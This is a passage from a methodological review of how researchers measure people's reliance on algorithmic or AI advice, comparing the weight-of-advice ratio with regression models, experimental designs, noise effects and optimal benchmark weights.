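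Both methods produce artificial advice. Yaniv's students became about 20% more accurate after seeing real answers, but hardly improved when the advice was set at fixed distances from their first estimates, since half of that advice pointed away from the truth. Schultze and colleagues had to drop 5.8% of trials in their first experiment because the calculated advice would have looked absurd, usually after someone had mistyped a first estimate. Choosing advice from a pool of real answers keeps it believable, but its distance from the first estimate matches the intended distance only approximately.

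When a study uses a model's actual predictions, the researcher can instead adjust for the gap afterwards. They can compare WOA within bands of similar gaps, then average across the bands using the same mix for both models. With 30% small gaps, 50% medium and 20% large, both models in the example have an average WOA of 0.29. The researcher can also include the gap in a statistical model of WOA. A straight-line term isn't enough when the relation is curved, so Schultze and colleagues added the logarithm of the gap. In the dual hurdle model, the gap can separately affect whether people decline the advice, whether they adopt it and how much weight compromisers give it.

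Adjusting for distance works only where the two models' distances from people's first estimates overlap. If one model is always close and the other always far away, the data can't show how people would treat both at the same distance.

Comparing people with the same gap between their first estimate and the model's can also mislead when the intervention changes that gap. Suppose training brings most people's first estimates closer to the model. Trained people who still have a large gap may be those who learned least, or they may be looking at cases where the model is wrong. Comparing them with untrained people who have the same gap would compare different kinds of people on different kinds of cases. To measure how training changes the response to a given gap, a researcher would need to set the gap after the training, for example by generating the advice from each person's new first estimate.

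## Regression models in place of the ratio

A researcher who calculates WOA turns each set of three numbers into one ratio before doing any analysis. Regression keeps the three numbers separate and estimates how the second estimate depends on the other two:

u₂ = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂m + error

If the model's prediction is one unit higher and the first estimate is the same, the expected second estimate changes by b₂. It changes by b₁ if the first estimate is one unit higher and the prediction is the same. The constant b₀ is added to the expected second estimate for every answer.

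### What WOA takes for granted

WOA comes from the equation u₂ = (1 − w)u₁ + w·m. This is the general model with b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 − w and b₂ = w, so anyone who uses WOA assumes that there is no constant and that b₁ and b₂ add up to 1. Subtracting u₁ from both sides of the general model shows what happens when these assumptions are wrong:

u₂ − u₁ = b₀ + b₂(m − u₁) + (b₁ + b₂ − 1)u₁ + error

Only the middle term is a response to the distance between the person and the model. WOA divides the whole shift by m − u₁, so it also counts the other terms as movement towards the model.

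Suppose people give the prediction a weight of 0.3 but also add 30 to every second estimate, perhaps because they realised that the neighbourhood is expensive. Then u₂ = 30 + 0.7u₁ + 0.3m.

| First estimate (u₁) | Model prediction (m) | Second estimate (u₂) | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 0.375 |
| 700 | 900 | 790 | 0.45 |
| 800 | 900 | 860 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |

Each WOA is 0.3 + 30/(m − u₁), so the upward drift matters most when the gap is small. The three people who started below the prediction have an average WOA of 0.475, and the one who started above it seems to have ignored it. The pooled least-squares weight is also too high, at 0.38, because it has no constant either. A regression with all three coefficients free gives exactly 0.3, since the example has no random error. In a real study, the drift would cancel out of the average WOA if people started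 equally far above and below the model, but not if the model's predictions were higher than nearly everyone's first estimates.

The constant b₀ can be hard to interpret because it may include some of the model's influence. For example, a series of high predictions might convince people that all apartments are expensive. A group that estimates twice without advice would help to settle this. Liu and Sinchaisri had no such group in their forecasting game, and they warn that the change in accuracy between the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of advice. They also fitted their weights without a constant and made them add up to 1, so their figure of 0.65 for the city's AI could include some general drift.

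The coefficients of u₁ and m may also add up to something other than 1. If u₂ = 80 + 0.6u₁ + 0.3m, they add up to 0.9. Since 80 is a tenth of 800, people are acting as if they took a weighted average of their own estimate, the prediction and a third figure of 800, which could be the typical price of the apartments they have seen. Someone who starts at 700 and sees a prediction of 700 would move to 710. A sum above 1 could mean that people raise their answers by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Random error in first estimates can also change the sum, so a value other than 1 doesn't prove that people used a third figure.

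A regression can't test these assumptions when everyone sees the same advice. In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, the advice was always 163 pounds, so b₂m was the same for everyone and a regression could not separate it from b₀. The regression could estimate b₁, but the weight on the advice is 1 − b₁ only if WOA's assumptions hold.

### Weights that vary by person and item

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weight with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between items. They object that ratios such as WOA mix inputs with an outcome. The first estimate and the advice are inputs to the revision and the second estimate is its outcome, but the numerator contains both estimates. A regression puts the outcome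 on one side of the equation and the inputs on the other. In a conference talk, *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, the same researchers grant that the ratio is intuitive and easy to calculate.

Rebholz (2023) sets out the model on a conference poster. For person i and item j, in the notation used here, it is

u₂ᵢⱼ = ωᵢⱼmᵢⱼ + (1 − ωᵢⱼ)u₁ᵢⱼ + error

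ωᵢⱼ = β₀ + sᵢ + tⱼ + effects of the conditions

The average weight is β₀. The term sᵢ adjusts it for person i, because some people generally take more advice than others, and tⱼ adjusts it for item j, because everyone takes more advice on some items than on others. This version has no constant, and the weights on u₁ and m still add up to 1, so it keeps WOA's assumptions. A general drift would therefore distort it too, and a researcher would have to add a constant to account for the drift.

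Subtracting u₁ from both sides shows how an experimental treatment enters the model:

u₂ᵢⱼ − u₁ᵢⱼ = ωᵢⱼ(mᵢⱼ − u₁ᵢⱼ) + error

Every term in ω multiplies the gap, so the treatment enters as an interaction with the gap rather than as an amount added to the answer. Suppose that lay people give human advice a weight of 0.30 and an algorithm's advice 0.45, while experts give both 0.20. If lay people receiving human advice are the baseline, β₀ is 0.30, the coefficient on the algorithm label is 0.15 and the coefficient on expertise is −0.10. The interaction between label and expertise has a coefficient of −0.15, which cancels the label's effect for experts.

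Researchers also use mixed-effects models with WOA as the outcome. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* describes one with terms for the source of the advice, the difficulty of the problem and their interaction. Such a model accounts for several answers from the same person, but the researcher must still calculate the ratios first and decide how to handle small gaps between the first estimate and the advice.

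### Why small gaps can stay in

When the weight is a coefficient, an answer with a small gap simply carries little information about it. The four people from the earlier example show how this works. Assume that people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that second estimates miss what each person's weight would predict by a standard deviation of 20. These two figures are made up, because four answers are far too few to estimate them. Leaving out differences between items, each person's influence on the average weight is proportional to

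1 / (0.4² + 20² / gap²)

| Person | Gap | WOA | Influence on average weight | Estimated personal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 0.75 | 36% | 0.74 |
| Ben | 100 | 0 | 29% | 0.02 |
| Cleo | 10 | 2 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Dan | 200 | −0.5 | 34% | −0.46 |

The average weight is 0.12. Ana's estimated weight is close to her WOA because a random error of 20 hardly matters with a gap of 400. Cleo's moves almost all the way to the group average because an error of 20 could easily explain her whole shift. The average weight would be 0.10 whether Cleo had started at 899 or 901, although the plain mean of the WOAs changed greatly between those two starting points.

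When all the answers were pooled under one weight, Ana had 76% of the influence on it. The table shows that she has little more influence than Dan in this approach, because she is still one person, however large her gap, and her weight may not be typical. Large gaps still matter more than small ones, and a mistyped first estimate can still distort the result.

### Experts, lay people and algorithms

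Rebholz and colleagues' poster applies the model to Logg and colleagues' experiment comparing national security professionals with lay people. The professionals gave advice significantly less weight than the lay people did. Lay people gave the algorithm more weight than human advice, while the professionals did not distinguish between the two. These findings agree with the original analysis of WOA, and Rebholz and colleagues describe them as replicating and extending algorithm appreciation.

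The agreement between the two analyses makes it less likely that the original result came from unstable ratios or the way Logg and colleagues handled them. Both analyses use the same answers, so their agreement isn't new evidence about how people behave. The experiment also had only four questions, which is very few for estimating how much the weight on advice varies between questions. Some answers were in pounds and others in percentages, which makes them harder to pool.

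The poster reports strict algorithm aversion, or egocentrism, only among the professionals. Since they treated both sources alike, this presumably means they favoured their own judgement, not that they preferred human advice. Their indifference to the source is also less certain than it looks, because there were only 70 of them and an average weight can miss the difference that Himmelstein and Budescu found in how often people copied each source outright.

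### Several advisers, or no first estimate

Regression can estimate a separate weight for each of several advisers. Rebholz's poster reanalyses an experiment by Molleman and colleagues in which people saw three pieces of advice at once. It reports no evidence that people weighted the pieces differently. The apparent differences between conditions arose because advice at a medium distance got more weight than advice that was very close or very far.

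Liu and Sinchaisri used separate weights to explain why people still made errors when the city AI's forecast mirrored the personal AI's on the other side of the true outcome. If w₀, w_E and w_P are the weights on a person's first forecast, the city's AI and the personal AI, the final error is

w₀(u₁ − y) + (w_P − w_E)(m_P − y)

where m_P is the personal AI's forecast. The weights they had estimated in earlier rounds were 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28. With those weights, someone whose first forecast was 60 too high, and who saw a personal AI forecast that was 50 too high, would finish 0.35 × 60 − 0.09 × 50 = 16.5 too high. The person's own first forecast, which the mirrored forecast did not take into account, pushes the answer 21 too high, and the unequal weights on the two AIs bring it back down by only 4.5.

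The poster also covers sequential collaboration, in which each person sees the previous person's answer and may change it without first making an independent estimate. WOA can't be calculated without that estimate, so the model is u₂ = ω·m + error, where m is the previous answer. The poster reports that ω did not change along the chain. But a high ω is weak evidence of influence. If the previous answer is 900, someone who ignores it and independently estimates the price at 880 still has an ω of 0.98.

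### Polynomial regression

A straight-line model can't show whether people respond differently to high and low predictions. According to Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *The Methodology and Theory of Future Research on Advice-Based Decisions*, Dalal and Baines argue that research on advice depends too heavily on WOA and similar formulas, and should move to polynomial regression, which is already popular in other areas of psychology and organisational research. The usual form adds two squares and a product:

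u₂ = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂m + b₃u₁² + b₄u₁m + b₅m² + error

The effect of a slightly higher prediction is now b₂ + b₄u₁ + 2b₅m, so it can depend on the person's first estimate and on the prediction. If b₄ is negative, people with high first estimates respond less to the model than people with low ones.

The extra terms can also show whether people respond differently to advice to raise an estimate than to advice to lower it. If b₃ and b₅ both equal k and b₄ equals −2k, the three terms combine into k(m − u₁)². If the shift is 0.4(m − u₁) + 0.0005(m − u₁)², someone who starts 200 below the prediction raises their estimate by 100, while someone who starts 200 above it lowers theirs by only 60. Their WOAs are 0.5 and 0.3, and an average of 0.4 would hide the difference.

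Polynomial regression also makes it possible to test what happens when the model agrees with the person, which is where WOA is undefined. If u₁ and m both equal x, the predicted second estimate is

b₀ + (b₁ + b₂)x + (b₃ + b₄ + b₅)x²

People who keep their answer when the model agrees with them should have b₀ = 0, b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₃ + b₄ + b₅ = 0.

Schultze and colleagues found that the weight people give advice depends on its distance from their first estimate. If people give distant advice less weight whether it is above or below that estimate, a squared gap can't represent that pattern, because it raises the weight in one direction and lowers it in the other. The model would need a different term, such as the signed gap multiplied by its absolute value.

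In their reply to Dalal and Baines and two other commentaries, Kämmer and colleagues say the new methods deserve consideration as additions to the existing ones. They argue that researchers should check whether findings hold up under different approaches to measurement. The reanalysis of the professionals and lay people is a small example of such a check.

### What the extra coefficients cost

The pooled weight is one number, the general model has three coefficients and the polynomial has six. Estimating a weight for each person requires many answers from that person. Liu and Sinchaisri had two rounds per person for each source shown alone, so they estimated only group weights. By contrast, in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged the direction of moving dots in 54 trials with each of seven artificial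 advisers.

First estimates and predictions also often rise and fall together, since both are low for a studio and high for a penthouse. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard errors of b₁ and b₂ are about 3.2 times as large as they would be with no correlation. Researchers may then be able to tell that the two coefficients add up to about 1, but not how much of the weight belongs to the model. Requiring the coefficients to add up to 1 makes the estimate more precise but brings back one of WOA's assumptions. With two advisers, the gap between the first estimate and one adviser's advice also has to vary separately from the gap for the other adviser. Liu and Sinchaisri confirmed that the two gaps in their data were not exact multiples of each other, which is the minimum needed to estimate two weights.

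A regression can estimate the average weight on advice precisely even when no participant gives the advice that weight on any trial. If half of the participants copy the AI's estimate and half ignore it, a mixed-effects model will show large differences between people, but it usually assumes that their weights are normally distributed, with most people near the middle. If each person copies the AI on half of the trials and ignores it on the rest, everyone's estimated weight will be about 0.5 and the switching will look like random error. Plotting the individual WOAs beside the regression would reveal both patterns.

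An average weight also can't show whether people adjust the weight they give to advice when they should. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information that it lacks. A researcher could test this by letting ω differ between cases with and without such information. If people used that information well, ω would be lower when they had it.

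### When the ratio is enough

The ratio is usually adequate when a researcher randomly assigns people to see the same advice under different labels, few gaps are near zero, and few WOAs fall below 0 or above 1. Random assignment should make any general drift affect both groups about equally. If each person answers only one question, a mixed-effects model adds little because it can't separate a person's usual weight from the error in a single answer.

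For some kinds of answer, the ratio is also easier to use than a regression on the raw numbers. In the experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants answered with directions on a circle, and the researchers divided the shift by the distance between the participant's and the adviser's judgements. A regression that treated the angles as ordinary numbers would place 359 degrees and 1 degree almost a full circle apart, although they differ by only two degrees.

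## How collecting the first estimate changes the result

WOA, the pooled weight and the regressions that use u₁ all treat the first estimate as the answer a person would have given without the model. That assumption fails if the person has already learned how the model works. Giving an estimate, or expecting to revise it, may also change how people use the advice. And a person whose answers vary slightly from one attempt to the next can seem to follow the model even when they ignore it.

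### First estimates that already contain the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the first problem in a pilot of their third apartment experiment. Participants priced one apartment, saw the model and its prediction, gave a final price, and then moved on to the next apartment. People with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the coming prediction than other participants did (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected first estimates to be similar in every group, because nobody had yet seen the prediction for that apartment.

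The researchers suspect that these participants had picked up the formula from earlier apartments and used it to price the next one. That could be a benefit of a simple, clear model, but it makes WOA misleading when comparing groups. For example, someone with no experience of the model might price an apartment at 700, then settle on 820 after seeing a prediction of 900. Their WOA is 120/200, or 0.6. If they had learned enough from earlier apartments to start at 740 and still settled on 820, their WOA would be 80/160, or 0.5. The model would have influenced the final price just as much, but part of its influence would have come before the first estimate.

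If the first estimate already gives the prediction a weight of λ, and the second gives it a total weight of W, then

measured WOA = (W − λ) / (1 − λ)

In the example, λ is 0.2 and W is 0.6. In the main experiment, the researchers kept λ at zero by introducing the model only after collecting all the first estimates.

People can also learn from advice that comes without a formula. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had 189 students estimate distances between European capitals. Everyone estimated ten distances without advice and then twenty more, for which some of them received an earlier participant's estimate each time. On these twenty, the first estimates of students without advice were wrong by an average of 70% of the true distance. Students with advice were wrong by 47% in their first estimates and 43% after revising them. Their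 final estimates were therefore 28 percentage points better than those of students without advice, but only 5 of those points came from revising the first estimates.

These averages make learning look more common than it was, because a few very poor estimators can raise a group's average error a lot. First estimates became more accurate for 64% of the students with advice and for 55% of those without. But a second experiment, in which 132 students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer, supports the main result. Students' first estimates were wrong by an average of 84% with the best adviser, 199% with no adviser and 235% with the worst adviser. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

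Collecting all the first estimates in advance prevents this learning from affecting WOA, but it also means the results don't include it. A researcher measuring how much a model influences its users over several months would want to include what they learn from it, and would have to compare these users with people who never see the model.

### Answering first changes how people use advice

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who answered before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. In all five studies, the people who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it. The researchers call this difference between the two groups' final answers the push-away effect. It differs from a negative WOA, which requires a first estimate, because people who saw the advice first didn't give one.

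In one of two studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph and earned a small bonus if they were within three years. Half of them read advice before they saw the photograph. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group. Those who read the advice first had less confidence in it.

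Advice that is a median guess will be close to the first answers of many people. When it was close, participants became confident and their final answers stayed near the advice. When it was far from their guess, they tended to ignore it. People who saw the advice first used it as a starting point and adjusted up or down from it. In another of the studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional clues.

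The result was different when the advice was extreme. In a study of 1,232 people, some participants received very high or very low advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw this advice before answering tended to anchor on it, and it influenced them more than it influenced people who had already given an estimate. Asking for one estimate instead of two can therefore produce larger or smaller deviations, depending on how typical the advice is.

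People who answered first were more accurate in that study, although both groups did better than people without advice. But when Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in foods from other people's estimates, those who were prevented from forming their own estimate beforehand were more accurate in all three studies. The two findings are compatible, because Rader and colleagues' participants could still judge the photograph for themselves after reading the advice, while the people in the calorie studies who had no opinion of their own had little information except other people's answers.

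Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that people who answered before seeing an AI's advice agreed with it less than people who saw it from the start. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before they saw it. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second (p = 0.04).

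Agreement was high in both groups partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays. When the AI marked a finding as present, the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start also reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it (p = 0.07). With so few radiologists, the size of this difference is uncertain. Its direction may differ from that of the push-away effect because a yes-or-no diagnosis can't be adjusted slightly away from the advice.

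The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The other group seems to have used the AI more, so these figures alone may understate how much radiologists use it. Some of the reluctance to revise may come from the effort of going back through a list of findings they had already finished. The two groups spent about the same time on each image, although the researchers had expected the extra step to take longer.

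Collecting a first answer can also change what counts as overreliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When the AI's answer was visible from the start, people agreed with a wrong answer on 2.1% of all trials. When it appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer, people accepted a wrong answer on 0.9% of trials.

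The results give no sign that delaying the advice reduced the number of mistakes people shared with the AI. People made the same mistake as the AI on 2.1% of trials without the delay and 2.8% with it. The second figure includes the 1.9% of trials on which people made the mistake on their own and so never saw the AI's answer. Leaving those trials out makes the delay seem to cut overreliance by more than half, but that comparison is less fair because the 2.1% must also include some people who would have made the mistake without the AI. Nobody can count them because they gave no first answer. The comparison between 2.1% and 2.8% rests on only three wrong AI answers per person in each condition.

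### Expecting advice

In most two-estimate experiments, people know from the start that they will get advice and can then change their answer, so they may give a rough first estimate and wait for help. People who think their first estimate is final may be more inclined to defend it. In *The Advice Less Taken*, Rebholz and Hütter (2022) ran five experiments to test whether people give less weight to advice they didn't expect.

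In the first two experiments, participants estimated the carbon footprints of all 16 products before seeing any advice. Some knew they would later receive advice and could revise their estimates, while others did not. In the third and fourth, participants finished one item before starting the next, and read before each one that they had either an 80% or a 20% chance of receiving advice. In the fifth, participants read that they had either an 80% or a 20% chance of being in the group that would get advice, then gave all their first estimates together, as in the first two experiments.

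| Experiment | People | First estimates | Expectation of advice | Difference in WOA (higher minus lower expectation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | all together | told or not told | −0.01 |
| 2 | 292 | all together | told or not told | −0.02 |
| 3 | 119 | one item at a time | 80% or 20% | +0.05 |
| 4 | 297 | one item at a time | 80% or 20% | +0.02 |
| 5 | 1,111 | all together | 80% or 20% | 0.00 |

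Only the differences in the third and fourth experiments were statistically significant. A later analysis of the first experiment showed a difference of 0.07 for advice at a medium distance, among participants who made both estimates without filling in a questionnaire about their feelings in between. The second experiment used only medium-distance advice and no questionnaire, and the difference did not appear again.

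The effect may depend on contrast, because each participant in the third and fourth experiments saw some items where advice was likely and others where it was unlikely. It is also much smaller than the label effects that Logg and colleagues found. The experiments cannot show whether expecting advice matters or only expecting a chance to revise, because participants who expected one always expected the other.

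The three experiments that collected all first estimates together found no overall effect of expecting advice on WOA. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study also gave all their first estimates together and did not expect advice, so this solution to the learning problem probably did not bias their WOA.

### A false weight from noise

People do not always give the same answer twice. If someone ignores the model and thinks about the question again, random differences between their two answers can look like movement towards the model's prediction.

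Let b be the person's belief about the price, and suppose that each answer is this belief plus a random error:

u₁ = b + e₁

u₂ = b + e₂

The shift and the signed gap are then

u₂ − u₁ = e₂ − e₁

m − u₁ = (m − b) − e₁

The error in the first estimate, e₁, appears in both the shift and the gap. If e₁ is negative, the first estimate is too low, which raises the gap and makes the second estimate likely to be higher than the first. The shift and the gap are therefore correlated even when the prediction has no effect.

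The pooled weight divides the average product of the shift and the gap by the average squared gap. Assume that the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of m − b. Every term in the product then averages zero except e₁ × e₁, which averages Var(noise), the variance of the error in the first estimate. If m − b also averages zero, the average squared gap is Var(m − b) + Var(noise). This gives

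false weight = Var(noise) / (Var(m − belief) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 and m − b, the model's prediction minus the person's belief, has a standard deviation of 100, the false weight is 2,500 / (10,000 + 2,500), or 0.2. If predictions tend to be above or below people's beliefs, the same formula still gives the slope from regressing the shift on the gap with a constant. The pooled weight is calculated without a constant, so its formula uses the average of (m − b)² instead of the variance of m − b.

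A small example shows where the 0.2 comes from. Two people both believe that an apartment is worth 800, and the model predicts 900. One first answers 750 and the other 850. Both ignore the prediction, think again and answer 800. The first person has a gap of 150 and a shift of +50, and the second has a gap of 50 and a shift of −50. The pooled weight is

(150 × 50 − 50 × 50) / (150² + 50²) = 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2

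The formula doesn't apply to an average of individual ratios. The two WOAs are 0.33 and −1, so their plain mean is −0.33, which suggests that people moved away from the model. Truncating the −1 to 0 changes the mean to 0.17.

False weight can make groups that treat the model in the same way seem to rely on it differently. For example, experts and novices might both ignore the model, with a spread of 100 in m − belief in each group. If the noise in their first estimates is 25 for experts and 100 for novices, the pooled weight will be 0.06 for experts and 0.5 for novices. The novices would seem much more reliant only because their first estimates are noisier.

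Noise also inflates the weight of people who do use the model. Suppose someone thinks again, and then gives the prediction a weight of w and their new answer a weight of 1 − w. If k is the false weight, the expected pooled weight is

k + (1 − k)w

With a false weight of 0.2, a real weight of 0.3 would appear as 0.44, while a real weight of 1 would still appear as 1. The error is largest for people who use the model least, so a study could easily miss underreliance.

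The problem disappears if people see their first answer and repeat it, because the two errors are then identical and the shift is zero. It also disappears if they start from that answer and close part of the gap to the advice, because WOA then measures exactly that part. If people only partly remember their first answer, the problem shrinks. For example, when the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the false weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reminded participants of their first price before showing the prediction, so noise probably added little to the participants' weights. But a reminder may also make people more reluctant to change their first answer, which would lower the weight.

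To measure this noise, a researcher needs people who estimate twice without advice. The control group in the distance experiment by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt did this, thinking again after their first estimate before giving a second. In the later phase, their average error was 70.2% on the first estimates and 70.6% on the second. Thinking again did not make them more accurate, but these figures don't show how often they changed their answers, because someone who moves from 100 too low to 100 too high has the same error both times.

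A more useful figure would be how far such a group moves towards predictions it never sees. The researcher can calculate a pooled weight as usual from the control group's two estimates and the prediction the other participants saw. If this weight is 0.2 for the control group and 0.44 for the people with advice, solving the equation above for w gives (0.44 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.3. This correction assumes that both groups are equally inconsistent and that people with advice rethink their answers as much as people without it. If people with advice mostly start from their first answer, the correction subtracts too much.

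### What each design can identify

The main alternative to collecting a first estimate is to randomise the prediction. Suppose half the participants see a prediction of 850 for an apartment and the other half see 950. If their average answers are 810 and 850, a difference of 100 in the prediction has changed the average answer by 40, so the average weight on the prediction is 0.4. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should have similar beliefs, noise and general drift, which cancel out in the comparison.

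| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open | Everyday use that it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate with the advice visible | how close answers are to the model, and the average effect of advice if a random group gets none | who moved, and how far | reading the AI's answer before working on the question |
| Two estimates | each person's shift and the share of the gap they closed | how much they would have moved without advice, and how they would have used it without answering first | checking a finished answer against the AI's |
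| Two estimates, plus a group that re-estimates without advice | the average shift that the advice caused, apart from drift and noise | how people would have used the advice without answering first | checking a finished answer against the AI's |
| One estimate with randomised predictions | the average weight on the prediction | each person's weight, unless they answer many questions | reading the AI's answer before working on the question |

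Randomised predictions can also improve a two-estimate experiment. A regression of u₂ on u₁ and m does not remove false weight when m comes from a real model. The prediction and the person's belief both tend to follow the true price, so if the first estimate is a noisy measure of that belief, the coefficient on m will reflect some of the belief that the first estimate misses. A random change to the prediction is unrelated to the belief, so its effect on the second estimate must come from the advice.

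The drawback is that the model didn't make some of the predictions people see. Large random changes make the predictions less accurate and may make people suspicious, while small ones require many participants. The result also applies only to the range of predictions in the experiment, because people may give distant advice a different weight.

A researcher can measure the effect of collecting a first estimate by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer before they see the advice, and randomly assigning people within each half to see a high or a low prediction. The difference between the average weights that the two halves give the advice shows how much answering first changes its influence. Rader and colleagues came close to this design in the study that gave people typical, very high or very low advice either before or after they made an estimate.

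The choice of design also depends on the kind of use the researcher wants to study. A two-estimate experiment fits second opinions, such as when a radiologist makes a diagnosis and then turns on the AI's assessment, better than it fits the many people who ask an AI system before they have an answer of their own. Researchers also need the first answer to calculate how good decisions could be if they combined the person's information with the AI's, according to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

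Both kinds of experiment usually make people look at advice they might not have asked for. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a two-estimate study of advice from several AI systems, participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to ensure they read its explanation. Outside the laboratory, people can skip the explanation or never ask for advice. When Kokje and colleagues let participants choose whether to see the AI's answer, participants asked for it on about 27% of trials and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. When everyone has to read the advice, the average result combines cases in which people want help with cases in which they don't.

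In everyday use, the advice may also depend on the first estimate. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who ask others for a number include their own thinking in the question between 20% and 50% of the time, which makes it harder for the adviser to judge independently. Suppose an adviser would have said 900 but says 850 after hearing the other person's first estimate of 700. If that person's second estimate is 775, their WOA is 75/150, or 0.5. Measured against the independent answer of 900, it would be 75/200, or 0.375.

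People can do the same with a chatbot by typing their own estimate into the question. Asking people to think for themselves first may make this more common. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought harder about a decision have their own view more readily in mind, and so are more likely to tell it to their adviser. Researchers studying such conversations would have to record the question as well as the answer, because the chatbot's prediction may already contain part of the person's first estimate.

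## What counts as too much or too little weight

A researcher needs a benchmark to judge whether a WOA is too high or too low. The benchmark weight (w*) is the weight on the model's prediction that would minimise the expected error of the second estimate. It depends on how accurate the person and the model are on their own, and on how much they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Deriving the benchmark weight

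Write the first estimate as y + e₁ and the model's prediction as y + eₘ, where y is the true value and e₁ and eₘ are errors. Suppose that both errors average zero, with standard deviations of s₁ for the person and sₘ for the model, and that their correlation is r. (Liu and Sinchaisri used the letter r for a ratio of variances.) If the person gives the prediction a weight of w, the error in the second estimate is (1 − w)e₁ + w·eₘ. Its expected square is

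(1 − w)²s₁² + w²sₘ² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁·sₘ

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)s₁² + 2w·sₘ² + 2(1 − 2w)r·s₁·sₘ = 0

Solving for w gives the benchmark:

w* = (s₁² − r·s₁·sₘ) / (s₁² + sₘ² − 2r·s₁·sₘ)

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, credit the two-forecast case to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

Suppose that the errors in a person's estimates of apartment prices have a standard deviation of 200, in thousands of dollars, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 100. If the errors are independent, w* is 40,000 / 50,000, or 0.8. The person's less accurate estimate should still get a fifth of the weight, because its errors partly cancel the model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, w* is 30,000 / 30,000, or 1, and the person should copy the model's prediction.

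With a still higher correlation, the benchmark rises above 1, reaching 1.33 at r = 0.8. When this person is 200 too high, the model is on average 80 too high, so the true price tends to lie beyond the prediction. Claeskens and colleagues show that w* stays between 0 and 1 only while r is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.5. Going past a prediction, as Cleo did, is therefore not always a mistake, although few people could know the correlation well enough to do it on purpose.

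A researcher who has the true values can calculate the benchmark directly from the data:

w* = Σ(m − u₁)(y − u₁) / Σ(m − u₁)²

The benchmark is calculated in the same way as the pooled weight, but with the true value in place of the second estimate, so the two can be compared directly. For Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, the benchmark is 174,600 / 210,100, or 0.83, and the pooled weight was 0.48. But all four priced the same apartment, so the 0.83 reflects a single error by the model, and a usable benchmark needs many apartments.

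The formula with sums also covers biased estimates, which are too high or too low on average. If the model in the example predicts 100 too much on average, its mean squared error rises from 10,000 to 20,000. With an unbiased person and independent errors, the benchmark falls to 40,000 / 60,000, or 0.67. Somebody who knew about the bias would do better to subtract 100 from every prediction and then give it a weight of 0.8. If the person's own estimates are also 100 too high on average, the benchmark returns to 0.8, because a weighted average of two estimates keeps any error that both contain in full.

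The same formula gives Logg and colleagues' benchmarks of 0.5 for one similar person and 1 for the combined estimate of 314 people. If everyone is equally accurate and all their errors are equally correlated, the right weight on the average of n other people is n / (n + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314.

### What the wrong weight costs

Any other constant weight adds a simple penalty to the smallest achievable error:

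expected squared error at w = expected squared error at w* + (w − w*)² × mean squared gap

The mean squared gap is the average of (m − u₁)², which equals the denominator of the formula for w*. With independent errors that have standard deviations of 200 and 100, the gap is 50,000 and the expected squared error at w* = 0.8 is 8,000. A weight of 0.6 is 0.2 below w*, which adds 0.2² × 50,000 = 2,000 and raises the error to 10,000. Copying the model, a weight of 1, gives the same expected squared error.

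The root-mean-square error rises modestly, from $89 to $100. The added expected squared error grows with the square of the distance from w*, so it is a quarter as large for a group that misses w* by 0.2 as for a group that misses by 0.4. A statistically significant difference from w* may therefore matter very little for accuracy.

When w* is positive, any weight between 0 and 2w* gives a smaller expected error than ignoring the model. People who give the model some weight, but less than w*, therefore still reduce their expected error. Their expected error increases only if they move away from the model's predictions or give them a weight greater than 2w*.

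Weights that vary for no good reason add error too. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight varies independently of the estimates, the expected squared error rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the example, someone who aims for a weight of 0.8 but varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 × 50,000 = 4,500. This brings their expected squared error to 12,500, the same as taking the plain average every time.

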